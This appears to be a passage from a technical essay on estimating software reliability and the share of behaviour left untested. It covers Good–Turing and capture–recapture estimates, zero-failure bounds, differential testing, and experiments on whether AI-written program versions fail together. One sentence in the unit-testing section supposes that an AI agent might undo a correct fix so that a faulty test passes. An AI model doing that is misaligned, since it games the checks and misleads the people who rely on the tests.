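This method can easily miss rare inputs. The best accuracy any classifier can achieve is (1 + D)/2, where D is the share of one distribution that would have to move to turn it into the other. Suppose that 0.35% of production requests belong to kinds that the tests never include, and the two sets otherwise match. Then D is 0.0035, and even the best possible classifier would be right only 50.2% of the time, because it would have to guess on all the other requests. That result is well within the range of chance.

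Deliberate oversampling creates the opposite problem. Legacy requests make up half of the shop's test set but only 5% of production requests. D is then 0.45, so a good classifier could reach 72.5% accuracy from the format alone. This difference is harmless because the weights correct for it. To find other differences, the shop should compare test and production requests within each class.

A result near 50% can also give false reassurance when both samples lack the same things. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) points out that a comparison may correctly find no shift between two datasets even though much of the traffic falls into states with very few examples. The classifier receives only the features that testers give it, so if those features describe the request but not the database mode, the comparison cannot detect that production uses autocommit. It also cannot anticipate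 a change in production, such as CrowdStrike's first rule with a specific pattern in the 21st field.

### Good–Turing: the share of traffic not yet seen

It is possible to estimate how much of production is missing from a sample by using only the sample itself. The method is named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and the mathematician Alan Turing, to whom Good credited it. If a sample contains n requests, and s kinds of request appear in it exactly once, the estimated chance that the next request is of a new kind is

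U ≈ s / n

If 35 kinds of request each appear exactly once in a sample of 10,000, about 0.35% of traffic consists of kinds missing from the sample.

This works because drawing one more request from production is almost the same as removing one at random from the 10,000 and checking whether its kind still appears among the other 9,999. The kind disappears only if the removed request was the only one of its kind, and the chance of that is 35 in 10,000. The reasoning assumes that the requests are independent draws from the same traffic. If one customer's faulty program sent the same odd request 50 times in an hour, that kind would not count as a singleton, even though it came from a single event.

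If the shop writes a test for every kind in the sample, an estimated 0.35% of traffic will have no corresponding test. This share is an upper limit on the failures that the unseen kinds could add, as with the untested crash in the refund example.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a kind. Pal and colleagues divided 1,533 short segments of recordings from wearable motion sensors into states, first by activity alone, then also by the sensor's tilt, and then also by the intensity of movement. The number of states rose from 14 to 44 to 78, and the share of data in states with few examples also rose. With a still finer division, about 95% of the data fell into states with fewer than five examples. They found a similar figure for 275 hospital admissions divided by diagnosis code, and concluded that the problem is general. But a few hundred cases spread over many codes will leave most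 codes with few examples in any field, so the 95% reflects the choice of kinds and the sample size as well as the risk. Testers should choose the kinds before they calculate the estimate, because they could otherwise lower it by merging kinds.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the same idea to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer automatically generates and runs large numbers of inputs. He compared it to how ecologists estimate the number of species in a forest from those they have caught. In his example, a "species" is the path an input takes through an image-processing library, libjpeg-turbo, together with whether the input crashes it. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had run 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives an estimated chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours, the estimate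 had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. The fuzzer had found no crash, and a first crash would count as a new species, so these figures are also estimated upper limits on the chance that the next input would cause a crash.

Estimating the total number of species is harder than estimating the share that is missing. Böhme uses a formula called Chao1, which adds roughly s²/(2d) unseen species to those already found, where s is the number that occurred exactly once and d is the number that occurred exactly twice. At 12 hours, d was 70, and the formula added about 1,430 paths to the 4,944 that the fuzzer had found, for a total of about 6,370. This estimate was too high, since after a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408. The 24-hour estimate of about 5,200 was too low, since the fuzzer later found more paths than that. Testers still use such estimates because,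 as *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) explains, nobody can determine which parts of a real program are reachable just by analysing its code.

Böhme notes that the statistical claims hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate. The claims also depend on how often the fuzzer generates each input, which may differ greatly from how often that input occurs in production. For example, one in ten customers might send an input that the fuzzer produces once in a billion attempts.

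*Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same formula to users' encounters with defects during a trial release, with users in place of the fuzzer. If 6 defects occur exactly once in 400 encounters, the estimate is 6/400, or 1.5%. No separate operational profile is necessary, because defects that affect more users appear more often in the reports. But the data must record every encounter. An ordinary bug tracker usually has one entry per defect, no matter how many people it affected, so using its data would make almost every defect look like a singleton.

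The estimate s/n, which the paper calls a conservative upper bound, is conservative only on average. In the paper's simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the average estimate was 29.3% and the average true value was 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of the simulated samples. With 100 encounters, this rose to 89%. s/n is therefore not a safe limit for a release when a team has only one small sample. Trial users may also differ from later customers, for instance by having newer machines or more patience.

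One defect can also keep users from reaching another. If a program crashes on its login screen, no user can reach a fault on the next page. The paper argues that a blocked, undiscovered fault cannot affect more users than the undiscovered defect blocking it, so the estimate already covers both. This holds for the program in its current state. Once developers repair a known crash, users reach code they could not reach before, and the team needs new reports to estimate what users will find there.

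### Capture–recapture: what two test sets both miss

Capture–recapture also comes from ecology. Biologists catch, mark, and release some animals, then later catch a second group. The share of marked animals in the second group indicates how much of the population they caught the first time. In software, two separately built test sets can serve as the two catches.

Suppose that one test set covers 40 behaviours of a program, another covers 30, and 20 of these are the same. The first set therefore contains 20 of the second set's 30 behaviours, or two-thirds. If it also contains two-thirds of all behaviours, the total is 40 ÷ ⅔ = 60. In general, the estimate is

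N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each set covers and m is the number they share. Biologists know it as the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. The two sets together cover 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 behaviours, so about 10 are missing from both.

| | In set B | Not in set B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In set A | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Not in set A | 10 | 10 (estimated) | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 60 |

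The formula is unstable when the overlap is small. If two sets cover 8 and 6 behaviours and share only one, it gives a total of 48. A correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, gives 30.5 instead. For the larger example, the correction makes little difference, giving 59.5. In *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) simulated two people looking for defects in code and found Chapman's version the most suitable of six methods for deciding whether to inspect the code again.

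The calculation assumes that the two sets are independent and that every behaviour is equally easy to cover. Both assumptions fail when the test authors have the same habits. Suppose a program has 100 behaviours, of which 50 are obvious and 50 obscure. Each set covers 70% of the obvious ones and 10% of the obscure ones, or 40 in total. Even if neither author has seen the other's work, the sets will share about 25 behaviours, nearly all of them obvious. The formula then gives an estimated total of 40 × 40 / 25 = 64 behaviours. Together the sets cover 55, so the estimate is that 9 are missing, when the true number is 45.

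This is a serious problem for AI-written tests because Shi and colleagues found that models tend to choose ordinary values. Two models with this habit will agree on many tests, so the formula will underestimate how much remains to be found. Asking the same model twice could make the estimate even worse. The estimate can also be too high if the test writers specialise. For example, if one tests only payments and the other only deliveries, their tests will have few behaviours in common.

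Studies of human inspectors have found the same tendency to underestimate. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared estimates with the known number of defects in requirements documents, which ranged from 15 to 29. Professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center inspected the documents. The estimates were generally too low, and those from fewer than four inspectors were rather inaccurate. The paper recommends the jackknife estimator, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. The study involved people reading documents, so the size of the error may differ for models writing tests.

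A third test set lets testers check for dependence between the other two. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that estimate numbers of patients from overlapping records, recommends at least three sources for this reason. In its example, hospital staff who record a diagnosis in one database often report it to the others too. For software, the third set could come from production incidents or from testers who work only from the specification. If it contains many behaviours that both of the other sets lack, the estimate based on those two was too low.

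Testers can also plant faults in a program and count how many the tests detect. If the tests find 16 of 20 planted faults, they may find about 80% of the real ones too. Briand and colleagues trace this idea to work by Mills in 1972, but cite an objection by Musa and others that planted faults are much easier to find than real ones. In that case, this method would also underestimate how many real faults remain.

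### What a run without failures can establish

If a program passes every test, the failure rate may still be above zero. Suppose that each test fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n tests all pass is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the results at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

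The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 3,000 random tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 0.1%. A program with a higher failure rate would pass all 3,000 tests less than 5% of the time. The probability that the program's failure rate is below 0.1% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the testers believed beforehand.

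| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed without a failure | Time at 0.1 seconds per test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 30 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 3.5 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 9.5 years |

The bound holds only if the tests are random draws from the operational profile, including its environments. Running 300 fixed tests ten times does not count as 3,000 tests, because a program that behaves the same way each time provides no new evidence on the later runs. Running 3,000 requests on one machine also gives no bound for other machines. Finally, the bound applies to the average failure rate over all traffic. A random sample of 3,000 requests would include only about 150 of the shop's legacy requests, which gives a bound of 2% for that class.

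The program must also stay the same. If a test fails and an AI agent rewrites the code, the earlier passes came from a different program, so the count should restart with new random inputs. The tests must also detect every failure. If the reference detects only half of them, and is equally likely to miss any failure, the limit doubles to 6/n. The limit can't be corrected this way for a mistake that the reference shares with the code.

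For life-critical software, even perfect tests may take too long. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to 114 years. A reliable estimate would take longer still, because it requires more than one failure.

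Butler and Finelli also examined whether developers could avoid such tests by measuring how reliability improves with each repair and projecting the trend forward. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would need to remove 23 faults to reach the target. At ten inputs per second, finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years because faults would be so rare by then. The projection also assumes that the trend from six repairs continues through all later repairs, which nobody could check in practice.

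They describe one exception. Testing time becomes manageable if a system receives inputs rarely but testers can run each test quickly. With the same reliability target and a tenth of a second per test, a system that receives one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing, and one that receives an input a month would need 16 days. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case.

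Most AI-written business software does not need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. For a refund service, a limit of 1 in 10,000 might be enough, and a computer could run the 30,000 tests in under an hour. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than running the program. The shop would need 30,000 correct refund amounts to compare with the program's output.

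## Getting expected answers from independent references

Nobody at the shop will calculate 30,000 expected refunds by hand. Testers can detect some failures without an expected answer, because a crash is wrong for any valid request. For other failures, they face the oracle problem, which is how to decide automatically whether an output is correct. The usual solution is to get the expected answers from another program.

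### Comparing a program with a reference

Differential testing means running two or more programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. If each input has only one correct output, a disagreement proves that at least one program is wrong. Programs that agree may still be wrong, because they may produce the same wrong output. Suppose the new refund function gets 100 of the 30,000 requests wrong, and the reference gives the same wrong amount for 40 of them. The comparison then reveals 60 failures and misses 40. It also flags some requests where only the reference is wrong, and someone has to separate these from the real failures.

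A trusted older program is often the best reference, since years of use have exposed many of its faults. But it can't supply expected answers for new features, and its output will differ from the new code's wherever a change was intended. If the shop has changed how it rounds discounts, the old program may give different amounts for thousands of correct refunds. It can also contain faults that nobody has noticed, and a model that started from the old code could copy them.

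A person can instead write a second solution from the same description. This is expensive for ordinary business software, but programming contests produce many human solutions to each problem, so researchers often use those. A model can write a second solution far more cheaply, but that solution is more likely to repeat the first program's mistakes. Asking a model for the expected amounts directly may be worse still. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that models can be less effective at predicting a program's output than at writing the program.

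Testers can also check a property, a rule that every correct output must satisfy, such as that a refund must never exceed what the customer paid. A property needs no second program and still works when an input has several correct outputs, but it may be too weak to catch a fault. For example, a refund of 40 passes this check even if the correct refund is 50. Dai and colleagues had models write properties for contest problems. Of the properties that accepted at least one program, 15% could not distinguish a correct program from an incorrect one, and in 36% of these cases the method went on to select an incorrect program.

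### The two-reference rule

Researchers who train models to write code need expected answers for millions of tests. Reinforcement learning rewards a model when its program passes the tests, so a wrong expected answer rewards wrong code. Two recent training pipelines guard against this by keeping a generated test only if trusted solutions agree on the output.

*Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) started with 28,315 contest problems that each had at least two trusted solutions. For each problem, a model wrote programs that generated 80 ordinary inputs and 20 boundary cases, such as empty or very large inputs. The paper's method ran two trusted solutions on every input, within the problem's time and memory limits, and kept the input only if the outputs were identical. If the inputs failed this check, the model received the error messages and rewrote its generator, up to three times.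 The final collection has 27,965 problems with an average of 86 tests each.

The rule discards good tests along with bad ones. About a quarter of the problems on Codeforces, a contest website, have several correct answers, so two correct solutions may print different ones. Two solutions may also differ in the last digit of a decimal number or in the format of the output. To recover some of these problems, Fu and colleagues had a model write a checker for each one, a program that decides whether an answer is acceptable. In a sample of 700 such problems, 334 checkers met the researchers' standard at first, and 426 did after a model reviewed and corrected them.

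In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also required human solutions to agree on the output of each generated test. They removed problems that had few correct solutions or whose supposedly correct solutions often turned out to be wrong. Of 12,275 problems, 2,723 remained. They note that when a solution fails a new test, the test may be invalid, the solution may have the wrong label, or the problem may be unsuitable. Discarding doubtful cases avoids having to find out which explanation is right.

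Suppose two references each give a wrong answer for 10 of 1,000 inputs, and give the same wrong answer for 4 of them. The rule discards the 12 inputs on which only one reference is wrong and keeps 988 tests, 4 of which have a wrong expected answer. The 12 discarded inputs are probably among the most useful, because a trusted solution got each of them wrong. A training pipeline with millions of tests can do without them, but the shop should have a person work out the correct refunds and keep the tests.

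The rule cannot detect the 4 shared mistakes. A correct program would fail the tests containing them, and a program with the same fault would pass. The rule's value therefore depends on how often trusted solutions make the same mistake.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers studied this question long before models could write code, because N-version programming depends on it. Chen and Avizienis proposed this method in 1978. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, all the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority's answer.

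The failures of two programs are independent if they coincide no more often than chance predicts from their separate failure rates. If each of three versions fails independently with probability p, the probability that at least two fail on the same input is

3p² − 2p³

With p = 1%, this is about 0.03%, so voting would cut the failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal version of the Launch Interceptor Program, which decides from radar data whether to launch a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million random inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post about the experiment and its recent replication, reports that two or more versions failed together on 1,255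 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if failures had been independent. The post adds that each version had its own 200 acceptance tests because a common set could have filtered out faults that several versions shared.

### The 2026 replication with AI agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The study combined 23 models with three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust) and had each of the 69 configurations write the program once. The models ran inside five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. Each agent received the original specification, 15 worked examples and a function for comparing decimal numbers, but no suggestion about which algorithm to use.

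The program checks 15 conditions, most of them geometric, on a set of points and combines the results into a launch decision. It outputs 241 true-or-false values. The researchers wrote their own reference program in Python and checked it with 82 unit tests. A version failed on an input if any of its values differed from the reference program's.

Of the 69 configurations, 48 passed all 200 acceptance tests. Twelve of the other 21 did not produce the required program, 5 wrote programs that crashed immediately, and 4 gave at least one wrong answer. The 48 passing versions then ran on the same million random inputs. Twenty-seven of them had no failures, while the worst failed on 10,469 inputs. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have been expected to fail on the same input 115.36 times. This happened 429 times, about 29 standard deviations more than expected.

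Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. To check this, a program must find the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many versions instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same unless the triangle has an angle above 90 degrees, and they can be very different if the triangle is flat. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, a version with this mistake wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

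Changing the language or the agent system did not prevent the mistake. In 146 pairs of versions written in different languages, both versions had at least one failure, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Agents in four of the five systems wrote programs with failures. The 11 admitted programs from the fifth system, Codex, had none, but a single specification is too little evidence to rank the systems.

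Some of the counted failures are open to dispute. Two other conditions concern the angle formed by three points, and the specification is unclear about whether to measure the angle inside the corner or the complementary one outside it. Both give the same result in exact arithmetic. But the specification's comparison function ignores very small differences, so the two measurements can lead to different results when an angle is very close to the limit. The reference program used the inside angle and versions by Gemini 3.1 Pro used the outside one, so those versions were counted as failures only because they didn't match the researchers' reading of an ambiguous text.

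A reference is therefore another version written by people who interpreted the same specification. If Ron and colleagues had made the circumcircle mistake in their own program, the experiment would have recorded failures for the versions that got the geometry right.

The acceptance tests were too few to detect the main fault. A version that fails on 419 of a million inputs, as many of these did, passes 200 random tests with probability

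(1 − 0.000419)²⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

Even the worst version had about a 12% chance of passing. A million inputs were enough to expose both, but the researchers drew them uniformly at random, so the counts do not measure how often the versions would fail on real radar data.

Shape of Code observes that the AI-written versions failed less often than the students' versions. The difference may be due more to the students than to the AI, since later experiments with human programmers also found much lower error rates than the 1986 experiment did.

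### What the majority vote removed

Ron and colleagues also tested whether voting helps when failures are not independent. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 versions and took the majority answer on every input. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single version to 130.99 for a group. No failures occurred in 68% of the groups, compared with 56% of the single versions. They conclude that N-version programming with AI agents is useful in practice.

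The average for single versions depends heavily on the worst one, which had 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures across all 48 versions (56%). The other 47 averaged about 173 failures each.

The published counts can also be used to estimate which failures the vote removed. They fit closely if 18 of the 48 versions, including the worst, fail on the same 419 inputs. A group of three then fails on those inputs whenever at least two of its members are among the 18, which is true of 5,406 of the 17,296 groups. The average would be 5,406 × 419 / 17,296 = 130.96 failures per group, almost exactly the reported figure.

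| Source of failures | Average per single version | Average per group of three |
|---|---|---|
| The 419 shared inputs | 157 | 131 |
| The worst version's other failures | 209 | Less than 1 |
| All remaining failures | 21 | Less than 1 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

On this estimate, voting removed nearly all the failures that only one or two versions had, but only about a sixth of those from the shared mistake. One unusually bad version accounts for about four-fifths of the total improvement. Voting therefore helps a team that can't tell which of its versions is the bad one. But the improvement is much smaller than it would have been if the versions had failed independently, and a team that had discarded the worst version after more testing would have gained far less from the vote.

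The evidence against independence is stronger than the comparison of 429 with 115 suggests, because the worst version accounts for most of the 115 predicted under independence. It failed so often that, by chance alone, it would fail on the same input as another version about 85 times. Without it, the prediction would fall to about 31, while the other versions would still share 419 failures.

### Testing whether failures are independent

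The Launch Interceptor Program is a single task, and its geometry may be unusually likely to mislead programmers. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 contest problems. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages from three styles of prompt, with five attempts for each combination. The researchers removed solutions that failed any of three basic tests and compared the failures of the rest.

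Their test of independence works for any two programs that have run on the same tests. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and the other fails F₂, the number of shared failures that chance predicts is

E = F₁ × F₂ / T

With 1,000 tests and 20 and 30 failures, E is 0.6. If the two programs actually share 12 failures, the next step is to compare the excess of 11.4 with the variation that chance would produce. The variance is

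V = F₁ × F₂ × (T − F₁) × (T − F₂) / (T² × (T − 1))

which is about 0.57 here, so the standard deviation is 0.76. Dividing 11.4 by 0.76 gives a score z of about 15. A score above 2 would already be unusual for independent failures.

In the study, z averaged 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on boundary cases. These averages are not directly comparable, because z cannot exceed √(T − 1) and the study used only 10 ordinary tests per problem, against about 21 boundary cases. Dividing z by that maximum gives the correlation between the two programs' failures, about 0.68 for ordinary tests and 0.77 for boundary cases. Programs seem to fail together more on boundary cases, but the difference is smaller than it looks from z alone. In the example with 1,000 tests, the correlation is 0.48, even though z is 15.

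Two programs can have a high score even if neither copied the other's mistakes, because the calculation treats all tests as equally difficult, and real tests are not. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 tests are hard, and that each program independently fails a random 10% of those and none of the rest. Each program then has about 10 failures, and the formula predicts 0.1 shared failures, but the true average is 1. Nogueira and colleagues analysed boundary cases separately to reduce this effect. Whatever the cause, a reference that fails on the same difficult inputs as the code is a poor guide to those inputs.

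Voting brought a small improvement. Single solutions passed all the tests for a problem in 88% of cases, groups of three in 90%, and groups of five in 91%. Voting achieved 0.43 of the gain expected from independent failures with three versions, and 0.44 with five. If failures had been independent, groups of five would have passed in roughly 95% of cases.

Mixing models helped most. Groups of three from a single model achieved 0.27 of the possible gain, while groups that mixed models achieved 0.44. Mixing languages raised the figure from 0.37 to 0.44, and mixing prompt styles raised it from 0.41 to 0.44. The best pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.59. But no combination was more reliable than the strongest model alone. GPT-OSS passed all the tests in 98% of cases, and its best combination, with GPT-4.1 mini, did so in 97%.

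Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs from 15 of the problems. In one problem about connections on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault, which was that they used only totals such as the size of the grid, not how its values were arranged. Two programs can therefore fail on different tests because of the same misunderstanding, and comparing their failed tests would not reveal that they share it.

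The study tested twelve models, most of which are now old, and did not include the largest available. Contest problems are also clearer and more self-contained than most business software. The researchers suggest that this makes independence easier to achieve, so ordinary software may show even more shared failures.

### Disagreement between samples as a warning

A team with no trusted reference can ask a model for the same program several times and compare the results. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, define a model's incoherence on a task as the chance that two of its programs give different outputs for the same input. If I is the incoherence and E is the chance that one program gives a wrong output, then

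I ≤ 2E

Two programs can disagree on a request only if at least one is wrong, and the chance of that is at most twice the model's average error rate. If two versions of the refund function disagree on 12% of requests, the model's programs must therefore be wrong on at least 6% of requests on average.

The researchers tested 16 models on two sets of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval, with 10 programs per task and 1,000 generated inputs. Where a model's programs made errors, at least two of them gave different outputs on 69% of MBPP tasks and 66% of HumanEval tasks. Comparing the programs only with each other could therefore detect about two-thirds of the tasks with errors.

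The lower bound can be far below the true error rate. On MBPP, the average incoherence was 12%, which implies an error rate of at least 6%, but the actual rate was 30%. Even on MBPP tasks where all the programs agreed, the average error rate was 19%. On HumanEval, the rate was about 5% when all the programs agreed, compared with 11% across all tasks. Errors are less likely when samples agree, but if a model misinterprets a task the same way every time, its programs won't disagree.

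Adding programs raised the detection rate much more than adding inputs. With GPT-4o on MBPP, the rate was 40% with 2 programs, 72% with 10 and 81% with 50, while the cost of generating them rose from about $2 to $44. Using ten times as many inputs raised the rate only from 71% to 74%. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, increased detection from 54% to about 80%, but this result needs some care because the randomness may also add new errors for the comparison to find.

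Valentin and colleagues report that their method produces no false alarms, but this holds only if every input has exactly one correct output. Dai and colleagues point out that many requests leave details open. If the task is to return any positive number from a list, one program may return the first and another the largest, and both are correct. The shop can reduce this problem by comparing only what matters, such as a refund's amount and status, and not the wording of the confirmation message.

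### Checking a program against a different task

When several programs for one task make the same mistake, comparing a program with a solution to a related task may help. Dai and colleagues call this semantic triangulation. A model rewrites the original task as a different one whose correct solutions have an exact, testable relationship to those of the original.

One such task is the inverse. Suppose a function takes an order and a returned item, and calculates the refund. The inverse takes the order and a refund amount, and lists every item whose return would produce that amount. The tester runs the function on an item and gives the resulting amount to the inverse. The list must include the original item, and every other item on it must produce the same refund. The lists for different amounts must also have no items in common, since returning one item cannot produce two refunds.

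The method works because a task and its inverse usually need different algorithms. If a program skips the last item in an order, for example, the inverse program will rarely contain an error that exactly cancels it. Restating the task helps much less. When Dai and colleagues translated descriptions from English into Chinese, the comparison was little better than ordinary agreement between samples.

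For tasks with several correct answers, the method adds a program that lists all of them. Suppose the task is to return a number that is either 1 or 2 greater than the input. A faulty listing program might include only the first option, returning {1} for an input of 0. The inverse program returns 0 and 1 as the inputs that can produce 2. Since 2 is missing from the list for 0, the two programs conflict, which reveals the fault. Once a listing program passes this check, the tester can judge ordinary solutions by checking whether their outputs appear in its lists.

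Dai and colleagues tested their tool with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on 175 contest problems and 31 further problems that accept several answers. For each problem, the tool either selected a program or abstained. They compared it with a method that selects a program only if at least half of the sampled programs behave the same way. Excluding each method's abstentions, the tool's accuracy was 11% higher on the first set and 76% higher on the second. In one problem, only 14% of GPT-4o's programs were correct, while 23% shared the same error. A vote would have chosen a program with that error, but the tool selected a correct one.

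Many functions have no practical inverse. If a function only returns yes or no, such as whether an order qualifies for a refund, the inverse would have to list every order that qualifies. The method is also limited to functions whose output depends only on their input, so it doesn't cover a crash in the middle of a database update. Even for suitable functions, it can't correct a misunderstanding that carries over to writing the inverse. If a model misreads the refund rule as ignoring discounts, it may write both the function and its inverse that way, and the two will match. Dai and colleagues assume that the description is unambiguous, which would rule out some of these cases, but that assumption doesn't hold in a real shop.

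### Choosing references whose errors differ

A reference version can reveal a mistake even when it would lose a majority vote, provided the tester investigates every disagreement. With three versions, a majority vote misses a mistake that two of them share, while investigating every disagreement misses it only if all three share it. Of the 48 Launch Interceptor versions, 18 appear to have the circumcircle mistake. If a tester compares one of these with another version chosen at random, the chance that the second version lacks the mistake, and so can reveal it, is 30 in 47, or 64%. With two extra versions, the chance that at least one can reveal it rises to 87%. The tester also needs enough inputs, because only about 13 in 30,000 random inputs would trigger the mistake, and a set of 200 would probably contain none.

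The extra versions should come from different models, because changing the model made a larger difference in Nogueira and colleagues' study than changing the language or the prompt. The models should also be accurate. A weak model may fail in different places from a strong one, but most of the disagreements it produces will come from its own errors, and each takes time to investigate. The model writing the reference should not see the code under test, or it may copy the mistake it is supposed to expose.

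Teams can measure how well a reference complements the code by running both on inputs with known answers, such as past incidents, and counting the inputs on which both fail, as in the example above. Choosing a model from a different company is a poor substitute for this measurement, because different companies' models made the same mistake in the Launch Interceptor experiment. The result applies only to the kinds of input in the sample, and a strong model may fail too rarely for the count to be informative.

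References written from the same specification can all share its gaps. Ron and colleagues suggest using shared failures to find the parts of a specification that need rewriting, and disagreements between programs can reveal those parts earlier. If two programs treat the refund of a shipping fee differently, the shop may find that nobody had decided how to handle it. Once someone with authority over refunds has chosen a rule, all the programs, including the reference, need to follow it.

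Agreements also need some checking, because comparing programs can't reveal a mistake they all share. The shop could randomly select 300 requests on which every program agrees and have someone who knows the refund policy calculate each amount by hand. If all 300 answers match the hand calculations, the zero-failure bound puts the share of wrong answers among the agreements below about 1%. This is a manageable amount of work, and it uses knowledge of the policy that none of the programs had.

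## Writing tests separately from the code

Comparing several programs on thousands of inputs takes time, so many teams rely on unit tests instead. A unit test is a short program that calls one function with a fixed input and compares the result with a fixed expected answer. A coding model can write dozens in a minute, but if it reads its own code first, the tests may only confirm what the code already does.

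### How a fault passes from code into tests

Suppose that the shop refunds what the customer actually paid, so an order priced at 50 with a discount of 10 should give a refund of 40. A model forgets the discount and then writes a test for its function:

```
def refund(price, discount):
    return price

assert refund(50, 10) == 50
```

The input is good because any discounted order triggers the fault. But the model took the expected answer from the function, so the test passes. The test will fail once somebody corrects the function, and a developer or an AI agent might then undo the correction to make the test pass.

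The model may have misread the refund policy, in which case it would probably have written the same wrong assertion without seeing the code. Or it may have understood the policy, made a mistake in the function, and copied the mistake into the test. Copying is a particular risk with language models because each piece of text they generate depends on everything already in the conversation, including faulty code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) calls this error propagation. Writing the tests in a new session without the code prevents copying but not a shared misreading, which is also why separately written implementations fail together.

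### Tests written with and without the code

Konstantinou and colleagues measured the effect of copying by having models write tests for faulty programs, with and without access to the code. The programs came from Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 (70B), DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. Each model wrote ten solutions to every task in three collections of Python problems: HumanEval+ (164 tasks), MBPP (974) and BigCodeBench (1,140), whose tasks are harder and often need external libraries.

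The researchers kept solutions that ran but gave a wrong output on at least one of the collection's own tests. They removed any that crashed or failed more than half of those tests. If several faulty solutions to a task remained, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests. A generated test counted as detecting the fault only if it failed on the faulty solution and passed on the collection's correct one.

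Tests written from the task description alone detected 25% of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code detected about 14%. The researchers selected the hardest fault for each task, so neither figure is a general detection rate. An ordinary mix of faults would include crashes and obvious errors that almost any test would catch. The comparison is still fair because both sets of tests ran on the same programs, and the difference was statistically significant for all five models.

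The table shows how many percentage points lower the detection rate was when the model had seen the code. Most averages are calculated from individual models' results. For chain of thought and the continued conversation, they are about one point higher than those stated in the paper.

| How the model wrote the tests | Average loss | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| From the description and the code | 13.2 | 9.1 to 18.2 |
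| From the code alone | 15.1 | Not stated |
| After summarising the code in words | 15.5 | 11.4 to 20.7 |
| After reasoning step by step (chain of thought) | 14.4 | 9.5 to 25.8 |
| With questions to check its first draft (chain of verification) | 13.4 | 7.6 to 16.7 |
| In the same conversation in which it wrote the code | 12.7 | 7.9 to 17.7 |

None of the prompting strategies made up for having seen the code. Adding the description to the code helped by only 1.9 points on average, so the models seem to have relied mainly on the code once they had it. Even deliberately vague descriptions of the MBPP tasks led to tests that scored 11 to 14 points better than those written from the full description with the code.

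Neither the number of tests nor code coverage explains the difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with chain of verification and 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set detected fewer faults. Tests written from the description covered 96% to 99% of lines on average, yet missed three-quarters of the faults. In many cases they also triggered faults less frequently than the other tests did, so their advantage probably lay in more accurate expected answers, though the researchers did not check the assertions directly.

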